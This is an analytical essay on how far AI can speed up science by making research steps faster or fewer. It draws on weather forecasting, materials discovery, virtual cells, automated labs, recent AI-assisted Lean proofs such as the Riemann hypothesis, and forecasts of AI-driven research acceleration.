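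Models that forecast a range of outcomes do better. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that they outperformed leading physics-based systems for most of the variables and forecast lengths it examined, even for values beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found the same for record heat on land. Its results do not rule out failures further from the training data. A local record is also a fairly easy test, since similar temperatures may have occurred elsewhere.

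Chaos in the atmosphere also limits every forecasting method, because small errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately makes forecasts useful for only about a week longer, and faster computing cannot supply those measurements.

Weather simulations have become faster and cheaper to run. This also helps research on forecasting, because scientists can quickly try a new model on past weather. They still have to wait ten days to check a ten-day forecast against weather that hasn't happened yet.

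### New materials

Materials scientists use learned models to imitate quantum-mechanical calculations. To simulate moving atoms, they calculate the force on each atom, move all the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. Calculating the forces with quantum mechanics is accurate but slow, so they train a model on examples of those calculations and use its predictions instead.

Each step typically covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes a billion steps. If the quantum calculation took a minute per step, the simulation would take 1,900 years. A learned model that needed a millisecond per step would finish in 12 days. Unlike AIFS, it would not reduce the number of steps, and it would still have to take them in order, since each one starts from the positions the last one produced.

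Other models predict which crystals are stable, meaning they will not break down into other substances. In 2023 Google DeepMind used its GNoME model to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, including more than 380,000 stable ones. The news article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* reports that Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in the GNoME database. They also found that more than 10% of the stable structures might be near duplicates of known crystals, with perhaps an atom or two replaced.

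Removing a tenth of the stable structures would still leave about 340,000. But a structure that differs from every known crystal may be impossible to make or useless, and a stability prediction cannot settle either question.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted materials. It ran for 17 days, according to 404 Media, and its developers announced dozens of "novel compounds". Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined all its products and concluded that "no new materials have been discovered in that work", as quoted by 404 Media.

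The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later wrote in *Author Correction* that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They rechecked the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The correction supports the claim that robots can make a chosen material without a person at the bench, but not the claim that they discovered dozens of materials.

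GNoME made it much quicker and cheaper to choose candidate materials, while A-Lab shortened the time needed to make each one. Neither showed that finding a useful material takes fewer rounds of making and testing.

### Virtual cells

A virtual-cell model predicts how a cell's gene activity changes after someone adds a drug or alters a gene. If the predictions were reliable, biologists could skip many laboratory experiments.

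Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. In one test, on cells in which researchers had increased the activity of two genes at once, all seven models had larger errors than a baseline that added together the effects of changing each gene separately. On genes whose combined effect differed from this sum, no model did better than predicting that nothing would change.

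How well deep learning models appear to perform depends on the score used. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* uses 14 datasets to argue that common scores cannot reliably separate good predictions from bad ones. On better-calibrated scores, deep models beat most simple methods and sometimes beat adding up the effects of the separate perturbations. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

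*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can score well and still mislead a biologist. In one test on unfamiliar donors, every model's predictions of the overall changes had a correlation above 0.9 with the real changes. But only about 35% of the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. A biologist choosing which genes to study next would need the list of 50 rather than the overall pattern.

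The contest that Wang and colleagues entered gives a more current measure. A score of 0 means doing no better than predicting the same average response for every altered gene, and 1 means matching a repeat of the real experiment. Most entries scored much closer to 0 than to 1. The median was 0.071, and Wang and colleagues' entry ranked 102nd of 807 teams with a score of 0.22 on cells it had not been trained on.

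The main obstacle is that biologists have never measured most of what these models need to predict. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and a pair can have different effects in different cells. Weather scientists can run a physics-based model to fill gaps in their observations, but biologists have no equally reliable simulation of a cell.

More data from gene-altering experiments could improve virtual cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on earlier experiments of this kind improved predictions, whereas training on large collections of unaltered cells helped little. Laboratories could run many such experiments in parallel, so the data are scarce mainly because of the total work required, not because the steps must be done in sequence. For now, virtual cells can help biologists choose experiments, but there is little evidence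 that they have reduced the number of rounds of experiments or the time each round takes.

### Alternatives to animal tests

Regulators require evidence that a drug is reasonably safe before a company tries it in people, and that evidence has usually come from animal tests. In September 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued a rule clarifying that companies can use other methods where appropriate, including computer models and "organs-on-chips", small devices that contain living human cells. The rule does not ban animal tests or lower the standard of evidence.

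A company therefore still has to show that its chosen method works. In draft guidance published in March 2026, the FDA asks companies to define what the method is for, explain its relevance to human biology, and show that its results are reliable and useful for the regulator's decision. Validating a method takes time, but companies can then use it for many later drugs, much as scientists can use one instrument for many discoveries.

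OncoDaily's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance to Reduce Non-Human Primate Testing for Monoclonal Antibodies* describes a December 2025 proposal to shorten or drop six-month toxicity studies in primates for certain antibody drugs. Dropping such a study could bring human trials forward by up to six months if they would otherwise have to wait for it, but may save only money and animals if the study runs alongside an early human trial.

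Better predictions could save more time by preventing failed trials. FDA's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* says that over 90% of drugs that are safe in animals fail in humans. But many of them fail because they do not work, which a better safety test would not reveal. So far the new rules let drug developers shorten or skip one step before human trials, but the trials themselves take as long as before.

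### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories still run experiments, but faster. Robots prepare and measure samples, and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a laboratory that could make and measure about 15 molecules a day, so testing its 51 candidates would take four days. Two of them emitted near-infrared light in a particularly promising way.

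*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such software saves. In the median study, the software reached its goal with a sixth of the experiments that the comparison method needed, but the savings ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Most studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which few scientists would do. In one comparison with human experts, the software needed ten trials and the experts needed 13 or 14. In another, 50 chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

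Software that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment may need fewer experiments but finish no sooner, because each one takes a separate round. Running experiments in large batches avoids much of this delay. Live in the Future describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory, to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. The project took six rounds averaging 6,000 experiments each, and reduced the cost from $698 to $422 per gram. One robot running the experiments one at a time, at ten minutes each, would have needed about eight months.

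Automated laboratories work best when a robot can do every step and the result appears quickly. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that the first ones had a narrow scope, worked poorly with other systems and relied on rules written by people. Better robots and software could overcome these limits, but they could not speed up the process under study, such as cells' response to a drug, which might take three weeks.

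## AI proofs and the search for shorter routes in mathematics

Mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow or a telescope to be ready, so every step in a chain of proofs consists of thinking and checking. AI can therefore speed up the whole chain, and it might also find a chain with fewer steps. These effects are easy to confuse because either would bring a theorem sooner. The best-documented case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November 2026.

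### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex values of *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* where it equals zero, determine how far the number of primes up to a given number differs from its expected value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros except the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on lie on the "critical line", where the real part of *s* is ½.

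Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the argument in about 700 pages. It concerns a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, minus the value one would expect. Call the difference *R*(*x*). The proof supposes that some zero lies off the line and derives a contradiction:

1. If a zero had a real part of 0.7, *R*(*x*) would have to rise above *x*^(−0.35) again and again, however large *x* became.
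2. But *R*(*x*) is at most a constant times *x*^(−½ + *δ*) for any positive *δ*. With *δ* = 0.1 this limit is a constant times *x*^(−0.4), which eventually falls below *x*^(−0.35) and stays there.
3. The same reasoning excludes every zero with a real part above ½. The zeros are symmetrical about the critical line, so there are none on the other side either.

Almost all the difficulty is in step 2. Its limit comes from two estimates of a determinant, which measures the volume that a set of functions spans. These functions come from a chain of *m* theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The upper estimate shrinks as *m* × *R* grows, while the lower estimate, which comes from deep results about whole numbers, keeps the volume from becoming too small. Together they limit *m* × *R* to a small power of *x*. Since *m* is about √*x*, *R* cannot be much larger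 than 1/√*x*.

When *x* is one million, the chain has 1,024 lifts. A single argument covers chains of any length, so the lifts don't each need their own theorem. A construction inside a proof can therefore be long without making the proof deeper.

The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge saw how the analogy might work, and Claude suggested making the chain √*x* lifts long. The first idea that led directly to the proof came on 6 October, about six weeks before the release, although Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student.

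Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as Lean code, with no written version. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Checking a written proof used to take far longer. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo on the same day as Alpöge's release. Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers who ran the draft through AI models had told Vakil of problems in the argument.

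### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's version has 175,187 files, 17,374,215 lines and a longest import chain of 203, according to the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It has 23 times as many files as Mathlib had in February, but its longest chain is only about a third longer. If every file took equally long to write, unlimited writers could have produced the library about 860 times as fast as one. The count seems to cover only Alpöge's own files, so the full chain through Mathlib down to the axioms is probably longer.

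On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version, also produced with Claude. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same five theorems in 794 files totalling about 76,000 lines. That is less than 0.5% of the original's line count.

Other mathematicians were meanwhile writing versions for people to read:

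| Date (2026) | Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 17.4 million lines | Yes |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | No, it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove |
| 25 November | Sernau and colleagues, in Lean | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| End of November | Liu's written proof | About 700 pages | Yes, using published theorems |
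| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | No, it leaves out one arithmetic bound |

In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) shows that the last part of the argument can be short. She leaves out a bound from the difficult part, which still takes hundreds of pages.

Cutting most of a proof's lines does not necessarily shorten its chain of dependent steps. Jay (2026), in the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorems did not use. This would have removed about 8% of the code at most, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across file boundaries, and then packed the result into definitions again.

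Much of the saving may therefore come from removing repetition. If 50 files prove nearly the same lemma separately, replacing them with one general lemma removes 49 files' worth of work. In the terms used for project plans, this reduces the work but not the span, because a theorem that needs the lemma is no closer to the axioms.

Some of the changes altered the route. Sernau told readers that certain parts needed completely different arguments, including one that removed everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of 1. That material had been on the recorded route to the Riemann hypothesis for five days but turned out to be unnecessary.

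The number of files does not determine how much shallower the new version is, since 794 files could form a chain of almost any length up to 794. A better test would compare the longest chain of declarations in each version, counted by the same rules. Both versions are in Lean, so researchers could run that test without understanding the proof.

The shortening did not require Anthropic's resources, either. Jay quotes a user, jychang, who had been rewriting the proof with a single agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. When Sernau's version appeared, jychang had 35,000 lines and estimated that the work was about 70% done. If that estimate was right, the finished version would have had about 50,000 lines, though the last 30% of a proof can contain most of its difficulty.

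### Partial results that the proof did not use

Before 2026, the best-known measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis was the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that it was more than a third, and Brian Conrey raised the bound to two fifths in 1989 (Lamzouri, 2026, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*). By 2020 others had reached five twelfths, about 41.7%, so the record had risen by less than nine percentage points in 46 years.

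The proven share of zeros then rose much faster. In August 2026, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (Alpöge and Furman) raised it above two thirds, and in October, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Knausgård, 2026) raised it to 67.35%. The full proof brought it to 100% a month later.

The steps between 67% and 100% were never part of the route to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so bypassing them would not mean that AI had skipped part of it. Each result in this line gives a proportion in the limit, as more and more zeros are counted, and even a limit of 100% would allow exceptions. For example, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but they make up 0% of the whole numbers in this sense. If zeros off the critical line were as rare as squares, the proportion on the line would be 100% and the Riemann hypothesis would still be false.

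The full proof instead supposes that one particular zero is off the line and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't matter how many other zeros are on the line. None of the six parts in Liu's outline uses a proportion of zeros on the line. The proof still needs some information about other zeros, because it must choose an auxiliary prime for which certain related functions have no zeros in a given region. Holtz makes a similar choice with a large sieve, a standard inequality about averages over many such functions.

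The older results could still have helped indirectly. Alpöge worked on both projects within a few months, and the August paper may have given him ideas or kept his attention on the problem. The paper would then be an inspiration, like the revolver that inspired a camera, rather than a logical prerequisite.

The 41.7% figure would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how close mathematicians were to proving the Riemann hypothesis, because the successful approach used a different part of number theory. The same could be true of other famous problems where the visible progress is an improving number.

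The full proof has not made the older line of work obsolete either. Under Alpöge and Furman's result, the zeros are also simple, meaning that none is repeated, as the zero of *x*² at *x* = 0 is. The Riemann hypothesis does not cover whether the zeros are simple, and *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), which cites Alpöge's proof, continues to study that question.

### Mathematics that the proof did use

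As a student, Alpöge had not imagined that the proof would need so much mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terry Tao's first impression was that it used much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

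The online atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists some of the tools behind the difficult estimate. They include Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations, and methods descended from Kenkichi Iwasawa's work of the 1950s. Lean's library lacked many of these theories, so Claude had to write them out. According to Jay, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original code, and the rest builds the tools it needs.

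The proof still depended on those decades of number theory, but AI made that work available to one project at once. Alpöge had little expertise in automorphic forms on larger groups, which the proof relies on heavily, and Claude supplied it. Without Claude, he would have had to learn the subject or find a collaborator who knew it, which is the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described.

Liu's version also bears on how much earlier mathematicians could have proved the theorem. It cites only existing literature for the results it does not prove, so all the large theories it depends on were already in print. The proof became possible, at least in principle, when mathematicians published the newest result it needs. If that was in the 1990s, they could have proved the Riemann hypothesis a generation ago, but if it was in 2020, there was little delay.

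The new ideas had prerequisites too. Alpöge first needed a new proof of a known theorem in a simpler setting, which convinced him that the method could work. He had also recognised part of the idea in an earlier mathematical result from OpenAI. So there was a chain of recent discoveries as well as the long chain of old ones, but each recent step took only days or weeks.

In an earlier project, AI retraced a chain that people had already completed. In 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared it with the original papers and found that it followed the same broad strategy. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones because the proof needed them only for particular curves, which reduced the work at those steps without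 removing them.

### Unique Games and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Two results from October 2026 in theoretical computer science were proved by different kinds of route. The first was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI proved. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one fixes the other. It says that, for some puzzles of this kind, it is NP-hard even to distinguish those where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where hardly any can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve.

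In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is better evidence of a new route than anything in the Riemann case, where most of the parts were old. But a new route can be longer than the old one. The new construction might also rest on some of the same foundations as earlier work, whose main partial success was the 2-to-2 Games Theorem of 2018, a weaker version of the conjecture.

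The second result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. In this problem, each of *n* variables must be set to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis said that every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. Refuting it required finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

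OpenAI released such a method on 26 October with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). "Simpler" may mean easier steps as well as fewer steps, so even this case does not measure a reduction in depth.

Anthropic had found its own refutation, and writes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Two companies reached the same result within about ten days of each other, after people had considered the hypothesis for a quarter of a century. As with other simultaneous discoveries, this suggests that a missing prerequisite had just become available. The prerequisite was most likely a sufficiently capable AI model, although both models could also have built on the same recent theorem.

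These results also show what mathematicians gain or lose by working out the consequences of a conjecture before it is proved. Number theorists had proved many theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture to a family of related functions. Alpöge's proof covers the functions that many of those theorems require, so those theorems became unconditional without further work. Computer scientists had likewise derived many consequences of the Unique Games Conjecture before anyone proved it.

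The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had assumed without proof, turned out to be false. They had used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Their reasoning was valid, but without the hypothesis it no longer supports that conclusion.

### Faster steps or fewer steps

There is strong evidence in all of these cases that AI shortened the time between steps. The next step after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took nine days. On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs that extend the result to the Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number systems, called totally real fields and CM fields. Dedekind zeta functions play the role of the Riemann zeta function for larger number systems.

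The two proofs also handled the families in different orders. Liu enlarged each field to a CM field and then worked back down, whereas AxiomMath proved the totally real case first and deduced the CM case from it. A reader of only one paper might think its order was necessary.

At nine days per link, a chain of 20 would take six months, even if no link were skipped. This rate is optimistic because both extensions reused the original proof's strategy, and a step that needs a new idea may take much longer. But it shows why mathematics can advance very quickly even if the depth stays the same.

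The evidence for fewer steps is more mixed. Sernau's rewriting removed at least one body of theory from the route to the Riemann hypothesis, and simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed within days. But both improved on AI's own first attempts, so they don't show that AI's routes are shorter than the ones people would eventually have found. The Unique Games proof uses a new construction, so its depth is unknown, and the Fermat proof followed the old route.

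## Estimates of how far AI can compress the chain

Nobody has measured the depth of science as a whole, the time each step would take with AI, or the share of research that could run in parallel. Forecasts of AI's effect on science therefore depend on assumptions about these quantities, and they differ largely because those assumptions differ.

### Ten times as many major discoveries

Amodei bases his estimate for biology on a small number of major discoveries, usually tools or techniques such as CRISPR or genome sequencing. He thinks that biologists make perhaps one a year and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He expects AI to make them at least ten times as often, and most other progress in biology and medicine to follow.

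He gives three reasons why more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. One is that very few researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. But repeated success can also come from better equipment or funding, and the record of simultaneous discovery suggests that rivals would often have succeeded soon afterwards.

He also argues that scientists could often have made the discoveries years earlier. The evidence on slack only partly supports this. Biologists could probably have edited genes with CRISPR five to ten years sooner, rather than 25, and most of the inventions Potter examined could not have come much earlier.

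Finally, he notes that successful projects often began small or as afterthoughts, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money. Krauss's list of cheap instruments fits this view, but the cameras that transformed cryo-electron microscopy do not.

Even if AI is good at making such discoveries, the estimate depends on how many of them can proceed at once. Amodei's examples are not all independent, since biologists worked out what CRISPR does only after genome sequencing had filled their databases. But the estimate allows for some dependence. At one a year, a century contains about 100 major discoveries. If each took a year from start to finish, they could all fit into a decade as long as no chain of dependent discoveries had more than ten links. If each took two years, the limit would be five links. Discoveries that each took a year could all fit into a single year only if none depended on another.

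Amodei assumes that few discoveries have to happen in sequence and that each takes little time. He thinks developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish, because clinical trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. A trial needs roughly a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Better drugs would therefore shorten recruitment, but not the time it takes to see whether patients stay well. He accepts that AI might double the human lifespan within ten years without anyone knowing it yet.

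### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader forecast covering technology as a whole. Their argument has four premises:

1. The amount of thinking that AI can contribute to research is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.
2. AI will probably match the combined research effort of all humans within two decades.
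3. Over the following ten years, research effort will grow about ten-million-fold, even if its growth slows to fivefold a year.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires only about a 600-fold increase.

The last figure comes from Charles Jones's equation for research effort, with *λ* set to 0.75. Making progress ten times faster immediately requires 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. Ideas then get harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase in effort is about 620-fold. With a ten-million-fold increase in effort, the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

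MacAskill and Moorhouse took the value of *λ* from earlier work that assumed it. The average published estimate is much lower, around 0.2. With that value, and *β* adjusted to fit the same history, their conservative scenario yields roughly 60 years of progress in the decade, which is well short of 300 years but still six times the normal speed.

They also account for experiments and equipment in a second version of the equation, where thinking makes up 70% of research effort and physical inputs make up 30%. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade would then need about a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, still far less than the increase they expect. But this version lets thinking replace experiments without limit, so enough thinking can produce any speed of progress even if laboratories run no more experiments than they do today.

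In a footnote, they give a third version in which AI does the most parallel tasks first and the remaining tasks are increasingly sequential. Progress then depends on the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast, and each further tenfold increase adds only 2.6 percentage points. This version leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. They acknowledge that with this included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

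None of the three versions includes a number of links or a minimum time per link, so none can represent a span.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer worries about slow experiments partly by arguing that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This might be true of progress averaged across fields, but it would not help a patient whose cure depends on a chain of slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, which could remove failed trials and perhaps whole links in the chain.

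### Faster minds rather than more of them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made serial dependence central to his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats time as a resource that allows events to happen one after another, and calls this "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel did not double its research staff to produce new chip generations twice as fast, and Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it had not yet made.

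He then argues that thinking takes up most of the time in most fields. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, their thinking must limit its progress more than its instruments do. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on a large telescope. The argument is weaker for biology, where cells may keep growing overnight.

Computers can do a great deal of serial thinking in a short time. A neuron fires around 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 successive steps. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 successive operations in a day, or roughly a billion a second.

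He accepts that a fast-thinking AI might have to wait for slow instruments, but doubts the wait would seem long to people watching, because the AI would look for quicker ways to act. One of his examples is protein structure prediction. He suggests that if AI could solve it by thought alone, technology built molecule by molecule might follow very soon.

AlphaFold 2 predicts most protein structures well, but it needed decades of experimental results, and the technology Yudkowsky envisioned has not followed in the six years since. This is only a partial test of his scenario, because he had in mind a far more capable AI that could also design the next steps.

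His estimate therefore depends mainly on the time per link. He says less about the number of links, although he believes that an extra decade helps science much more than extra researchers do. He considers whether this is because discoveries have to build on one another, but finds it more plausible that scientific institutions use additional people badly, a problem that a single AI running on more computers might not have.

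### Tasks that AI does not improve

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some research tasks but not others. Suppose that a share *s* of research spending goes on tasks that AI makes *m* times as productive. His formula for the immediate speedup is then:

speedup = [1 − *s*(1 − *m*^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*)

The exponent *b* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the other tasks hold research back. If *b* is 1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. As *b* approaches 0, the limit on speedup disappears, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's second equation. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about the value of *b*.

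Jones mostly uses a *b* of one half. About a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings rather than people. If everything in that third became 100 times as productive, research would speed up by a factor of 2.04. If it became infinitely productive, the factor would rise only to 2.25. If AI could improve only half of that third, because the rest is things like telescopes and electricity, the limit would be 1.44.

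This limit of 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law would give, because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. The extra spending helps if the laboratory can use more technicians or run more samples at once, but it can't shorten a three-week wait for cells to respond to a drug.

AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks people do now. The table shows the greatest possible speedup when AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over. The middle column is based on Jones's assumption that all non-labour inputs also become infinitely productive. The last column applies the same formula to the case where half of the spending on those inputs goes on things AI cannot improve.

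| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | All other inputs also improve without limit | Half of other inputs do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 56 | 11 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks in the middle column and nearly four fifths in the last. If AI did all the human work infinitely well and no other input improved, the speedup would be at most 9-fold, or 11-fold with MacAskill and Moorhouse's slightly higher share for thinking, so a century of progress in a decade would be barely possible.

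The value of one half for *b* has some support. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated *b* for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about that value in the typical field. But they compared research by different people, and machines might substitute for one another more or less easily than people do. Jones adds that in his own field, economics, a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in the field has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

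He also disputes that fast fields can make up for slow ones. People need food, housing and health as well as software, so the slowest areas may limit the economy's gain, as they do within a laboratory. But even a small speedup would matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, which is the 1.44 case, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

The formula assumes a share of tasks that AI can improve, but does not account for the order of the tasks. It gives the same result for two fields with the same share, even if one consists of 1,000 separate projects and the other of a single chain.

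### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research will mean more progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find that, by any available measure, progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more research with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

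They suggest several ways in which AI could make the queue longer. Scientists can read only so many papers, so a flood of new ones may push them toward work that is already famous. Errors are another risk, since machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI became common. Accurate predictions could also help a wrong theory survive, as they did when astronomers kept adding small circles to planetary orbits around the Earth.

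They assume that the absorption lag takes up much of each link in the chain and that AI will lengthen this lag. One reply is that their evidence concerns AI from 2025 and earlier, which mostly helped people write code and papers. Newer systems can also do some of the checking. For instance, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release.

This reply is a better answer to the problem of errors than to the problem of limited attention. Submissions to STOC have doubled, which is the kind of flood Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and even a correct proof can go unread. Their argument would be much weaker if AI systems read and built on one another's results without waiting for people.

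MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute the constant pace in the historical figures to ideas becoming harder to find, while Yudkowsky attributes it mainly to institutions. A long chain of dependent discoveries would produce the same pattern, because extra researchers would mostly work on things outside the chain. Data on total effort and total progress cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Where discovery has sped up

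The evaluation organisation METR compared records from before and after January 2026 to see whether the actual rate of discovery had changed, in an August 2026 note titled *How much has discovery accelerated?* The clearest rise was in security flaws found in software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, though discoveries may not have. Solutions to Erdős problems also became more frequent, but the dates are unreliable and the rise began in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain. On five older lists of open problems, METR found three problems that mathematicians had solved with AI in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists, came later.

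The third group consisted of seven series of records for making algorithms faster or better, and none showed a clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still gaining at that rate.

Serial dependence could explain part of this pattern. Thousands of AI agents can look for separate security flaws at the same time, and finding one rarely requires finding another first, whereas setting a new record in computer chess requires improving on a program that already includes most earlier improvements. But METR lists simpler possible explanations, including increased spending on finding security flaws and companies keeping their best algorithms secret.

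One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result themselves, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That drop was about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. In November the company added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean. A series that looks flat may therefore need one good idea rather than a long chain of small ones.

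### The speed of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, it could later speed up everything else, but the evidence from AI companies conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Jones's formula would predict this if writing code were only one of several tasks that limit the work.

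METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a much larger change at OpenAI. It calculated that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The two findings could both be correct, since they concern different companies and different measures. DeepMind tracked an index of its models' abilities, while OpenAI measured its models' loss, or prediction error, on the company's own code. A faster fall in loss does not necessarily bring an equal gain in ability. It also does not show that AI caused the improvement, which could have come from more computing power or a few good human ideas.

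### Choosing the steps in advance

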